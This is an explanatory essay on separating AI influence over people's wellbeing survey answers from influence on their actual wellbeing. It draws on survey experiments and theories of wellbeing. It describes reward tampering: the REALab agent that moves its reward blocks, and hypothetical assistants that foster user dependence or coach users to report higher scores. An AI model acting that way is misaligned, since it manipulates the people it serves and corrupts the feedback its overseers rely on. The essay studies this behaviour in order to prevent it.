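# Separating influence on the wellbeing report from influence on wellbeing itself

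## What does it mean to influence a wellbeing report rather than wellbeing?

A wellbeing report is the answer a person gives when asked how well their life is going. Governments, charities and researchers collect these reports because nobody can observe another person's wellbeing directly. The answer depends both on how the person's life is going and on how they turn that into a number. A pay rise or a long conversation with a chatbot may improve someone's life, but it may also change what they mean by a 7. When nobody gains from the answer, this second effect is mostly a statistical nuisance. It is a more serious problem when an AI system is rewarded based on the answers, because the system can then increase its reward by changing how people answer.

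### The questions

The best-known wellbeing question is the Cantril ladder, which the Gallup World Poll puts to more than 100,000 people in about 140 countries in a typical year. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and name the step they stand on. The World Happiness Report ranks countries on this question alone. Official surveys more often ask about life satisfaction. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends that statistics offices use the wording "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", also answered from 0 to 10. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD member countries were collecting data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

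Psychologists often prefer several questions to one. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Diener, Emmons, Larsen and Griffin published in 1985, has five statements. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the ratings add up to a total between 5 and 35. The English form, *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), labels a total of 20 neutral and 31 or more "extremely satisfied". One statement says that the respondent's life is close to their ideal in most ways. A person may come to agree with it more strongly because their life has moved closer to their ideal, or because their ideal has changed to be more like the life they already have, and researchers can't tell from the total which of these happened.

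The economist Leonard Goff formalizes this in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes* (2022). He writes a person's happiness as H = h(X, U), where X is whatever the researcher is studying, such as income, and U is everything else that affects happiness. The person's answer is R = r(H, V), where V is whatever makes two equally happy people answer differently. He calls r the reporting function. His main requirement for it is weak. When V is fixed, a rise in happiness must never lower the answer.

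The reporting function matters most when X can change it. If a lottery hands out money at random, winners and losers start with the same mix of answering habits, so a gap in their later answers reflects a gap in happiness, as long as winning doesn't change those habits. That may be a fair assumption for money, but Goff warns that it may be a strong one for schooling, since education could change a person's idea of what an "eight" out of ten is. Much smaller things also affect how people answer. The OECD notes that people give higher answers on average over the telephone than face to face, and it advises survey designers not to put wellbeing questions straight after questions about income or discrimination.

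### Two routes to the same number

Let W be the person's wellbeing, meaning how well their life is going for them, on whichever theory of wellbeing one holds. Y is their report. Z is the reporting process, meaning everything that turns wellbeing into an answer: the person's standards, how they use the scale, their motives towards whoever is asking, and the setting of the question. A is the action of the system under study.

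A causal graph shows how such quantities hang together. Each quantity is a point on a diagram, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second. A chain of arrows is a path, along which a change at one end can travel to the other. Here the graph has two paths from the action to the report. One is A→W→Y: the system does something, the person's life goes better, and the answer rises because the life has improved. The other is A→Z→Y: the system does something, the person answers differently, and the answer rises for that reason. Anyone who sets out to improve lives wants the first path and has no use for the second. (A fuller graph would have more arrows. Wellbeing might affect a person's standards, for instance.)

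One can think of the report as a sensor that the system it evaluates can affect directly. A heating controller judged by a thermometer can raise the reading by warming the room or, if it can reach the thermometer, by warming only the thermometer.

This becomes a practical worry in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. Training then makes the actions that brought high rewards more likely. Textbook versions assume that the system's actions cannot affect the scoring. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In its simulated world, an agent (the learning system) moves about a room collecting apples, and a pair of blocks on the floor stores the reward as the distance between them along one axis. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. An agent that learned from moment-to-moment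 reward ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks to carry them around, since moving a block changed the stored number by far more than an apple could.

Shifting either block distorts the reading, but for different lengths of time. Each new reward repositions the second block, so shifting that block distorts the reading only until the next update. Shifting the first block, the reference point, distorts every later reading as well. Putting someone in a good mood just before a survey is like shifting the second block. Changing the standard by which they judge their life is like shifting the first, because the new standard will still affect their answers in the next survey.

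Kumar and colleagues' running example is a personal assistant that might be rewarded according to how satisfied the user says they are with the current situation. Such an assistant could get better ratings by making the user dependent on addictive games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls this feedback tampering, which means influencing the users whose feedback trains the system's model of reward. Feedback tampering is a type of reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides reward tampering into tampering with the function that computes the reward and tampering with that function's inputs.

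Kumar and colleagues observe that tampering is easier to avoid when the task has little to do with the feedback, as when a robot moves objects and a human watches, and harder when the task requires talking to the person who gives the feedback. A wellbeing assistant is a hard case because it has to talk to its users, often about how their lives are going, and the same conversations can change W and Z together. A developer can lock the database that stores the users' answers, but can't isolate the users from the assistant.

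### Help and coach

We can compare the methods on one small example with invented numbers. Suppose Y = W + Z, and a user starts with W = 6 and Z = 0, so they answer 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The system can take one of two actions.

"Help" improves the user's sleep, which raises wellbeing by 0.5 and leaves the reporting process unchanged. "Coach" teaches the user that contented people answer 8. This raises wellbeing slightly, say by 0.1, and adds 0.9 to the answer through Z.

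| Action | Wellbeing (W) | Reporting process (Z) | Report (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Help | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Coach | 6.1 | 0.9 | 7.0 |

A system rewarded for reported wellbeing will coach the user, because coaching leads to a report of 7.0 and helping leads to one of 6.5. If the reward were based on wellbeing itself, the system would help, since helping leaves the user's wellbeing at 6.5 rather than 6.1. The system can learn to coach without planning to deceive anyone or distinguishing wellbeing from reports of it. If it tries each action on a thousand such users, the coached users report higher scores, and training makes coaching more common.

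The report of 7.0 could also come from W = 7 and Z = 0, which would be a great success, or from W = 5 and Z = 2, which would mean that the user is worse off than at the start. Someone who sees only Y can't tell the three cases apart.

The equation simplifies by putting wellbeing and the reporting process on the scale of the answers and assuming that one more unit of wellbeing always adds one unit to the report. Wellbeing researchers routinely make a similar assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable? (2025)* calls it a "near-universally adopted assumption" that people's use of the scale is linear in their underlying wellbeing, and examines how far published findings depend on it. Goff assumes much less, but the arithmetic is harder to follow. The example also stipulates which changes in a person's outlook belong to W and which to Z, although philosophers dispute this.

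### Who would train on such answers?

Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare candidate replies and training favours the kind they prefer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference, object that this teaches a model to please people in the next turn of the conversation. For personal advice, they want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. To measure it, they suggest asking willing users follow-up questions days or weeks later, and using the answers at first to evaluate models and then, "where validated, as training signals". They name the Satisfaction with Life Scale among the instruments for studies. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Alignment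 Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, that ratings of a conversation capture immediate relief and miss slower harms such as emotional dependence or the loss of skills.

The complaint about next-turn approval is sound, and a delayed survey partly answers it, because a pleasant mood will usually have faded after three weeks. But delay doesn't undo coaching, since a user who has learned that contented people answer 8 will probably still know it three weeks later. A longer horizon also gives the system more time to influence Z. Denton and colleagues themselves expect that habitual use can reshape a person's emotional baseline, which people partly rely on when they rate their lives.

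Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-ups can be biased and sparse and can put privacy at risk, and they want explicit limits on manipulation in training. Their condition that the surveys be validated first is sensible, though it may help less than it seems to. A survey might track wellbeing well among users of a model that was never rewarded on it. Once the survey supplies the reward, training will reinforce whatever raises the answers, and the answers may stop tracking wellbeing. The most expensive signal they discuss, a comparison of whole conversations by whether the user ends with less regret or more clarity, will often depend on the user's own account as well.

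A simpler loop of this kind already runs in a commercial product. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Viewers see a small box under some videos where they can choose "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". The company shows the box on about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of the boxes, so at most about one view in 10,000 yields an answer. The ranking model learns from these answers to place the kinds of videos that viewers mark as satisfying above others. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, the questionnaire's satisfaction measure rose by 0.929% in one part of the service and 0.531% in another, compared with the recommender then in use.

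This is satisfaction with a video, not with a life, and a ranking model that only picks videos has few ways to teach viewers how to answer. But the way Li and colleagues treat the answers is also relevant to wellbeing reports. They take the answers as the viewer's true satisfaction, and part of their evidence for success is a rise in reported satisfaction on the same questionnaire they trained on. They did check the answers against behaviour, and viewers who chose "Satisfied" also engaged with that video more than they usually did with videos. This gives some reason to trust the answers as they stand, but the check would not detect a feed that gradually lowered its viewers' standards, since those viewers might also click "Satisfied" and keep watching.

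### What would count as separating the two

Separating the influences means being able to say how much of a change in the report came through wellbeing, and giving the system credit for that much only. The definition needs a baseline, a default with which to compare the action; in the example it is doing neither. Let the action have its full effect on W, keep Z as it would have been under the baseline, and work out the report the person would then have given. The credit is the difference between that imagined report and the baseline report:

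credit = Y(W under the action, Z under the baseline) − Y(W under the baseline, Z under the baseline)

For help, this gives 6.5 − 6.0 = 0.5. For coach, it gives 6.1 − 6.0 = 0.1, and the other 0.9 is not rewarded. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes the same approach for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for.

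The definition allows the system to affect Z, as long as the system gains nothing from that effect. A complete ban on affecting Z would rule out a good deal of help, because someone who sleeps properly for the first time in years, for example, may come to use the scale differently.

An ordinary experiment doesn't isolate the effect on wellbeing either. If users are randomly assigned to coaching or to nothing, the coached group will report 1.0 more on average. That correctly estimates the effect on the report, Y, but overstates the effect on wellbeing, W, tenfold.

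A method could be useful without recovering the exact figures, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Help leads to a report 0.5 above the baseline, and coach to one 1.0 above it. If a correction leaves help's score unchanged, it must take more than 0.5 off coach's before the system does better by helping. Removing half of the 0.9 that came through Z would leave coach with 0.55, so the system would still coach.

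## Can a life-satisfaction report be moved while wellbeing stays the same?

The worked example stipulates that coaching adds 0.9 to the user's answer through the reporting process. Survey researchers have tested whether real answers can move this way by randomly assigning people to versions of a survey that differ in a detail too small to change anyone's life, such as the order of the questions or whether an interviewer hears the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in how well their lives are going, so if their average answers differ, the detail must have acted through Z.

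This reasoning fails if the detail does affect wellbeing. An annoying question might put someone in a worse mood for the rest of the interview, and if wellbeing is feeling good, that slightly lowers their wellbeing. But the ladder and life-satisfaction questions are about life as a whole, which a few minutes of irritation can hardly make much worse. A large difference between the groups is therefore almost entirely a difference in reporting.

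### Politics before the ladder

In 2008 Gallup was interviewing about 1,000 Americans a day. Because it was an election year, interviewers began with questions about politics, such as whether the respondent approved of the president, and asked the Cantril ladder question immediately afterward. The average ladder score shifted when Gallup changed the political questions, so from January 2009 it asked them of only a random half of respondents. That half placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower than the others.

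In the same poll, unemployed people placed themselves about 0.8 of a rung below people with full-time jobs. A couple of questions about politics therefore lowered the average answer by about three-quarters of this gap. The effect of losing a job may be smaller than 0.8 of a rung, since some people are out of work because of poor health, which would lower their answers anyway.

In April 2009 Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder question, asking whether respondents were satisfied with their personal life today. The gap between the two halves fell to less than 0.1. Adding this one question produced the largest change in three years of daily ladder scores, a period that included the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Anyone who relied on the uncorrected scores would have concluded that Americans had more than recovered from the financial crisis by the spring of 2009,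 when unemployment was still rising.

People who had answered the political questions were also 1.7 percentage points more likely to report having felt a lot of stress the day before. The effect is small but good evidence that reports can change while wellbeing stays the same, because a question someone hears today can't have made yesterday more stressful.

The effect varies between respondents. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's evaluations of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. The political questions also made older people look better off relative to the young. Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) later reproduced the basic effect among 4,500 online workers and in a nationally representative sample of 906 people. They tried three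 ways of removing it, using buffer questions or a text that redirected attention. One reduced the effect among the online workers, but this result did not replicate in the national sample, so Gallup's repair may not work everywhere.

Order effects can also be much smaller. *Prevalence of context effects* analyses an experiment in the Indonesian Family Life Survey, which asked more than 21,000 people about 12 feelings they might have had the day before, in one of four orders, chosen at random. When the question about sadness came immediately before the one about happiness, men were 2.5 percentage points less likely to say they had been very happy, and women 1.8 points less likely. Questions about boredom or anger in the same position made no detectable difference.

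### Who hears the answer

*Survey Design and the Determinants of Subjective Wellbeing* (Holford and Pudney, 2015) used a British panel of 1,500 households set up for experiments on survey methods. In 2009, some people rated their lives aloud to an interviewer in their home, while others, chosen at random, entered the rating privately on the interviewer's laptop. On a scale from 1 to 7, women who used the laptop gave ratings 0.63 points lower on average than those who answered aloud. Men's ratings were 0.33 points lower, but with only 177 men, this gap could more easily be due to chance. Among men and women together, 61% answered 6 or 7 face to face, compared with 52% on the laptop.

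Other changes to the survey had smaller effects. Asking people first whether they were satisfied or dissatisfied, and then how strongly, raised women's average by about 0.26 but had no clear effect on men's. Moving the life-satisfaction question from early in the interview to near the end made no detectable difference, although the late version came after questions about political affiliation. A year later, Holford and Pudney switched most people to a different format. The format then made little difference, even though the groups were larger. They suggest that people may have remembered their earlier answers.

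From 1996, members of the British Household Panel rated their jobs twice during a single visit, once aloud to an interviewer and again on a paper form. Conti and Pudney (2008), in *If you're happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, found that only 45% gave the same number both times. Another 30% answered one point higher to the interviewer, and 11% one point lower. Privacy may explain only part of the gap, because this was not a randomized experiment and the form also had different labels and came after questions about anxiety and divorce.

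Women also gave the interviewer higher ratings when their children were present and lower ones when their partner was, but neither affected what they wrote on the form. Conti and Pudney speculate that people avoid sounding too satisfied in front of a partner because it would weaken their bargaining position at home.

Conti and Pudney also studied a change in the labels. In 1991 only the numbers 1, 4 and 7 on the job-satisfaction scale had words next to them; from 1992 every number did. Among women who answered between 4 and 7 in both 1991 and 1992, about 42% chose 7 in 1991. Among women who answered in that range in both 1992 and 1993, about 29% chose 7 in 1992. The pattern of answers barely changed between 1992 and 1993, when the labels stayed the same, so a sudden change in people's jobs is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Holford and Pudney, who did randomize labels, found only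 weak effects, but their groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

These shifts can be compared with the effects of real hardship. In addition to Gallup's figure for unemployment, *Happiness and public choice* (Frey and Stutzer, 2010) cites one from Germany. As unemployment in a region rises from about 4%, the lowest level in the data, to nearly 20%, the highest, the life satisfaction of private-sector employees there falls by 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column of the table gives each shift as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers, which is a crude way to compare different questions but shows the order of magnitude.

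| Comparison | Scale | Difference in average answer | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions first, against none (Gallup) | 0–10 | −0.6 | 6% |
| The same, with the added personal question (Gallup) | 0–10 | less than 0.1 | under 1% |
| Laptop against interviewer, women (Holford and Pudney) | 1–7 | −0.63 | 10% |
| Laptop against interviewer, men (Holford and Pudney) | 1–7 | −0.33 | 6% |
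| Unemployed against full-time work (Gallup) | 0–10 | −0.8 | 8% |
| Highest against lowest regional unemployment (Frey and Stutzer) | 0–10 | −0.56 | 6% |

### Three channels

A survey detail can change an answer by changing what comes to mind. Nobody reviews their whole life in the few seconds before answering, and the wording leaves much open to interpretation. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) asked respondents which parts of life they had thought about when answering, over what period, and whether they had considered only themselves or their families too. The Gallup result fits this explanation well. Politics was on people's minds and bothered those who disliked the state of the country, and a question about their personal life turned their attention back to their own lives.

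A detail can also change how people use the scale (Goff's reporting function). Labels and response formats work mainly this way. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, randomly varied the response scales in an American panel and found that the scale used affected how wellbeing answers related to demographic characteristics.

Finally, people may have a number in mind and give a different one because of who will hear it. The effects of interviewers, partners and children are the best evidence for this, though the experiments don't isolate it perfectly. In Holford and Pudney's experiment, the laptop showed the options in a horizontal row and the interviewer's card listed them vertically, so privacy wasn't the only difference. In a later comparison of two private methods, men rated their health at 4.70 on a laptop and 5.12 on paper, which is hard to explain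 by privacy.

An AI assistant that talks to someone for months could use all three channels. It could bring up good news shortly before a survey, or steer the conversation away from politics. These effects probably fade quickly, and a developer can make them harder to produce by choosing survey dates the assistant can't predict. A lasting habit of attention would still affect the report on an unpredictable date, but it may also make the person's life better.

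The second channel seems the most open to slow influence. A survey designer fixes the printed labels but can't fix what a user thinks an 8 looks like, and months of conversation offer many chances to suggest it. The coach in the worked example does exactly this. (Researchers try to detect such changes with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional lives for everyone to rate, and with calibration questions.)

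The third channel depends partly on who runs the survey. If the assistant asks the question, a user who has grown fond of it may not want to disappoint it. Answering privately to an outside organisation should help, but a user who believes low scores will lead the company to withdraw the assistant still has a reason to overstate their satisfaction.

### Reports still carry information

Wellbeing reports can still be informative despite these experiments. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) analysed about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people over four decades in three countries. People who gave lower ratings to their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods were more likely to leave them later, and people who rated their health lower were more likely to end up in hospital. The relationship was close to a straight line. Workers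 who rated their job 6 out of 7 had only a 10% probability of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships*. Frey and Stutzer, who oppose making happiness a policy target, accept that the answers carry information. They cite evidence that people who report being happy smile more in company and are also rated as happy by their friends and families.

Many supposed context effects have also turned out to be weak. Some early experiments suggested that a passing mood could strongly affect how people rated their lives. In nine later replications, each with 118 to 401 participants, most of the effects were not significant, and the rest were much smaller than in the original experiments. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes an experiment that put people in good or bad moods and found little or no effect on how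 they described their work, health and personality, though it does not rule out an effect on attitudes such as job satisfaction. A researcher writing on the blog Replication Index rejects the widespread belief that life-satisfaction judgments are too sensitive to context to be of much use.

If every respondent answers the same questions in the same order and setting, the survey's own influence is roughly constant and mostly drops out of comparisons, which is a good defence of ordinary survey research. Holford and Pudney found that conclusions about what affects satisfaction were less vulnerable to survey design than average satisfaction scores were. But even those conclusions can depend on how the survey is done. Conti and Pudney found that women's pay seemed unrelated to their job satisfaction when they answered an interviewer, but clearly related when they answered on paper.

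The fact that life-satisfaction answers predict behaviour is a weaker safeguard when someone is trying to raise those answers. Holford and Pudney point out that a measure can correlate with the true quantity and still contain errors large enough to ruin an analysis. If coaching added one point to everyone's answer, the people with the lowest answers would still be the most likely to leave their jobs, and the correlation would be as strong as before, even though the whole rise in the average would be spurious. Kaiser and Oswald's evidence strongly supports the claim that differences between people's answers mean something, but it doesn't establish that a rise produced by an interested party means the same thing.

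### When the answers become a target

Frey and Stutzer argue that using a happiness index for political purposes would damage it in two ways. Governments and interest groups would try to manipulate the index, and if they couldn't, they would promote another one that suited them better. Citizens who knew that their answers influenced policy would have a reason to misreport how happy they were. Frey and Stutzer connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control.

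Their evidence comes from other statistics. Some governments have lowered the unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Before the European Monetary Union, countries had to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP, and several, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to appear to comply. *Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) adds that economic measures such as gross national product are less open to distortion than a happiness index would be, and that constitutional safeguards could reduce but not eliminate the distortion. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, repeats the worry about both governments and citizens.

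The analogy is plausible, but Frey and Stutzer give no example of a government changing its citizens' answers. A finance ministry can reclassify its own spending more easily than the answers people give an independent polling company. Citizens also seem to have little incentive to misreport in a national survey, because one answer among thousands will hardly affect policy.

Both parts of the argument are stronger for a personal assistant, because it talks to the people who give the answers, which a finance ministry rarely does, and because a user's answer may visibly change how the assistant treats them. Frey and Stutzer also imagine a government that first lowers people's material aspirations so that they appreciate later gains more. They doubt that the goal of maximizing happiness can settle whether such a policy is acceptable, and would leave the decision to citizens when they choose a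 constitution. An assistant could lower aspirations in the same way, in conversation with each user.

### Minutes and months

The randomized experiments show that a report can move by roughly 5 to 10% of the scale while wellbeing stays practically the same. They didn't test deliberate, sustained influence, since each compared a few versions of a survey and none of the researchers was trying to push the answers as high as possible. Training would favour whatever raised the answers most, so a system's effect could be larger. It could also be smaller if users tire of the coaching, or if they remember their previous answers and stick to them, as Holford and Pudney suspect their respondents did. We don't know how much months of conversation with such a system would raise the average answer.

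In the worked example, coaching adds 0.9 through Z. That may be too high, because it is larger than any shift measured on a scale from 0 to 10. But the system would choose coaching for any value above 0.4, and Gallup's political questions moved the average answer by 0.6.

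## Does feeling better because of a changed belief count as a gain in wellbeing?

Changing what people believe about their lives may affect those lives, whereas changing the order of survey questions hardly does. If an assistant convinces a user that their friends admire them, the user may feel happier as well as report higher wellbeing. On some theories of wellbeing, the user's life is going better even if the belief is false. This effect follows the path A→belief→Y, and whether the assistant deserves credit for it depends on whether the path passes through wellbeing (W) or only through the reporting process (Z).

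Consider four cases. In each, suppose that the person feels better afterwards and that their answer rises from 6 to 7.

1. A therapist helps a client to see that their colleagues like them. The client had wrongly believed the opposite.
2. An assistant falsely assures a user that their failing marriage is sound.
3. An assistant describes a user's life in true statements only, but mentions the successes and leaves out the setbacks.
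4. An assistant persuades a user who keeps missing out on promotion to care about their garden instead.

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) identifies room for another, a life-satisfaction theory, which is about a person's judgement of their own life. None of the standard theories is about that judgement; hedonism is about feelings and desire theories are about desires.

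### Hedonism and the experience machine

According to hedonism, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A belief can affect wellbeing only by changing how someone feels, and its truth doesn't matter in itself. All four people feel better, so all four are better off, at least for now. The same goes for a patient who hurts less because they expect a treatment to work. A hedonist may still advise against the false reassurance because the user could suffer more when the marriage ends, but that is an objection to its later effects. A hedonist also wouldn't count every rise in the answer as a gain. Someone might come to rate their life higher without feeling any better, and that rise would belong to Z.

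The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagines a machine that gives people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. They would float in a tank, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Should they plug in for life? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which runs roughly like this:

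1. If only experiences matter to wellbeing, a life in the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life with less pleasure.
2. Most people, thinking only of their own good, would refuse to plug in.
3. The best explanation for their refusal is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
4. So experiences aren't all that matters to wellbeing, and hedonism is false.

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) provides some evidence for the second premise. Of 79 students asked about Nozick's machine, 66 (84%) preferred to live in reality.

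The philosopher Felipe De Brigard challenged the third premise in 2010 by asking students with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when he told them nothing about their life outside, 13% when they would be in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people refused Nozick's machine because they valued reality, most of them should have wanted to leave De Brigard's, at least for Monaco. He attributes the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he mentions risk aversion as another possible influence.

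These results are weaker than they appear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13% who would leave De Brigard's, but for the students in that group, leaving meant going to prison. The students who knew nothing about life outside are a better comparison, and 54% of them chose to leave. Each group had only 24 students (Weijers, 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*), so one student makes the difference between 54% and 50%.

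People may also have a good reason to stay where they are, because leaving could mean losing everyone they know. Basil Smith proposed this explanation, and Weijers tested it on American online workers. Of 140 people, 42% thought accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. Another 101 people read that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of them would accept.

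In his earlier study, Weijers tried to reduce status quo bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. About 55% said the stranger should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug into Nozick's. Weijers attributed only about 12 percentage points of this difference to neutralising the status quo, and the rest to choosing for someone else and removing other distractions.

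The machine also offered Boris far more pleasure than reality did. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 said that Boris should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to say the lives were equally good. The missing option may not have mattered much, since only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. But Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality in this version, so anyone with even a slight doubt about hedonism should choose it for him.

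Status quo bias therefore weakens Nozick's argument but does not show that hedonism is true. Many people seem to give reality some weight but also seem willing to trade it for enough pleasure, which Rowland calls "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism". If these people are right, the false reassurance benefits the user by comforting them and harms them by misleading them. The comfort would then raise W, but the user's answer would overstate the gain.

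### Deception and desire

Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman avoids this problem because it involves no choice between staying and leaving. Two businessmen live lives that feel exactly alike, and both die believing that their families loved them and their colleagues respected them. One of them is right, but the people around the other were deceiving him for personal gain. The first man's life seems to have gone better for him. If it did, something besides experience must matter to wellbeing, because the two lives felt the same.

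The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements distort comparisons between lives that feel the same, because a life in touch with reality also contributes more to the world. Weijers argues in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* that structural problems make the example unreliable evidence about wellbeing. The businessman would also give up no comfort for the truth, whereas the user with the failing marriage would have to give up some. Someone who accepts Kagan's conclusion could still think that reassuring this user does more good than harm.

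According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, so the deceived businessman was worse off because he wanted his family to love him and they didn't. Believing that they loved him didn't satisfy that desire. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, distinguishes two versions. Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about what a person can detect by introspection, so an undetected deception makes no difference. The Success Theory counts all of a person's preferences about their own life, so someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if other people deceive them.

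On the Success Theory, false reassurance doesn't give the user the good marriage they want. It satisfies their wish to stop worrying but frustrates any wish to know the truth, so their wellbeing may fall even though they report higher wellbeing. The selective account may satisfy a wish to feel proud, but it doesn't help satisfy the user's desires about their work or family.

In the therapist's case, the client wanted their colleagues to like them, and the colleagues already did, so correcting the belief doesn't fulfil that desire. The correction still counts as a gain because the client also wanted to stop feeling miserable and to know where they stood, and they may now accept invitations they used to turn down. A desire theorist and a hedonist can agree that the client is better off but disagree about how much.

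Changing the desires themselves causes more trouble. If every fulfilled desire adds to wellbeing, an assistant could benefit people by creating desires and then fulfilling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Parfit's example of an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning. A free and endless supply would fulfil that desire every day, but that hardly seems a reason to start taking the drug. It is similarly doubtful that an assistant would benefit a user by making them crave its company every evening and then providing it.

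One solution is to give priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, such as the wish not to become an addict. Another is to ask what people would want if they were fully informed. That helps with the selective account, because the user might want something different if they knew about the setbacks. But it doesn't settle the garden case because, as Heathwood points out in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, even a fully informed person could coherently change what they want for its own sake. The user might know everything relevant about promotion and gardening and still be open to persuasion either way.

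### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

On the simplest life-satisfaction theory, people are well off to the extent that they judge their own lives favourably. If the higher answers are sincere, all four people are better off.

This theory also moves the boundary between W and Z. Survey researchers treat a change in someone's standards as a change in reporting, which belongs to Z. But if satisfaction is wellbeing, someone who lowers their standards and becomes more satisfied has gained wellbeing, and the change belongs to W. People could then improve their lives by deciding to be satisfied with whatever they have, a consequence that critics call automaximisation. Learning that contented people answer 8 would still belong to Z if it changed the number someone reported without making them more satisfied.

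Deprivation can have a similar effect without any decision. The political theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people adjust to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who comes to think that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want something else. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have lived with poverty or subordination for years often come to expect little, so their satisfaction can hide how badly off they are.

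L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), tries to exclude such cases while keeping the person's own judgement central. He defines wellbeing as authentic happiness, which is informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. According to the philosopher Petersen, Sumner adds the information requirement because of counterexamples to hedonism such as the deceived businessman. A missing fact matters only if learning it would change how the person felt about their life, given their own priorities. The autonomy requirement excludes satisfaction based on values that come from indoctrination or manipulation.

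The therapist's client meets both requirements. The user with the failing marriage probably wouldn't stay satisfied after learning the truth, so their new satisfaction doesn't count. Satisfaction that comes from the selective account counts if the user would be just as satisfied after hearing about the setbacks, which a developer could check by telling them and asking again. Whether the new gardener is better off depends on how the assistant persuaded them. Their new aim may well be autonomous if the assistant gave reasons they could weigh and reject, but it probably isn't if the assistant wore them down over several months.

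Sumner lets each person decide how much the truth should matter to them, and several philosophers doubt that this can work. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism. For example, a businessman might not care if his family only pretended to love him. He would still be satisfied if he learned the truth, so on Sumner's view his ignorance would not reduce his wellbeing.

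Hawkins argues in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that theories based on people's attitudes have to separate flawed attitudes from sound ones, which is especially hard to do while treating the individual's own perspective as the final authority. Suppose a user wholeheartedly endorses values that an assistant taught them. The theorist can either accept the endorsement, even though the assistant produced it, or overrule the user.

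An objective standard of wellbeing makes it easier to overrule the user, but Sumner rejects such standards. He thinks that requiring a life to really be good for the person would be circular, and that moral or perfectionist standards measure something other than wellbeing. Badhwar argues in *Happiness* that both objections fail.

### Goods that don't depend on approval

According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship and knowledge are typical examples, and some philosophers add autonomy. The therapist's client gains knowledge and perhaps closer friendships. The false reassurance takes knowledge away, though it may still do some good if pleasure is also on the list. The selective account gives the user true beliefs, but probably a less accurate picture of their life as a whole.

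Such theories handle adaptive preferences straightforwardly, because they count illness as bad even for people who no longer mind being ill. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, and used it to criticise the conditions of people who had learned not to want these things.

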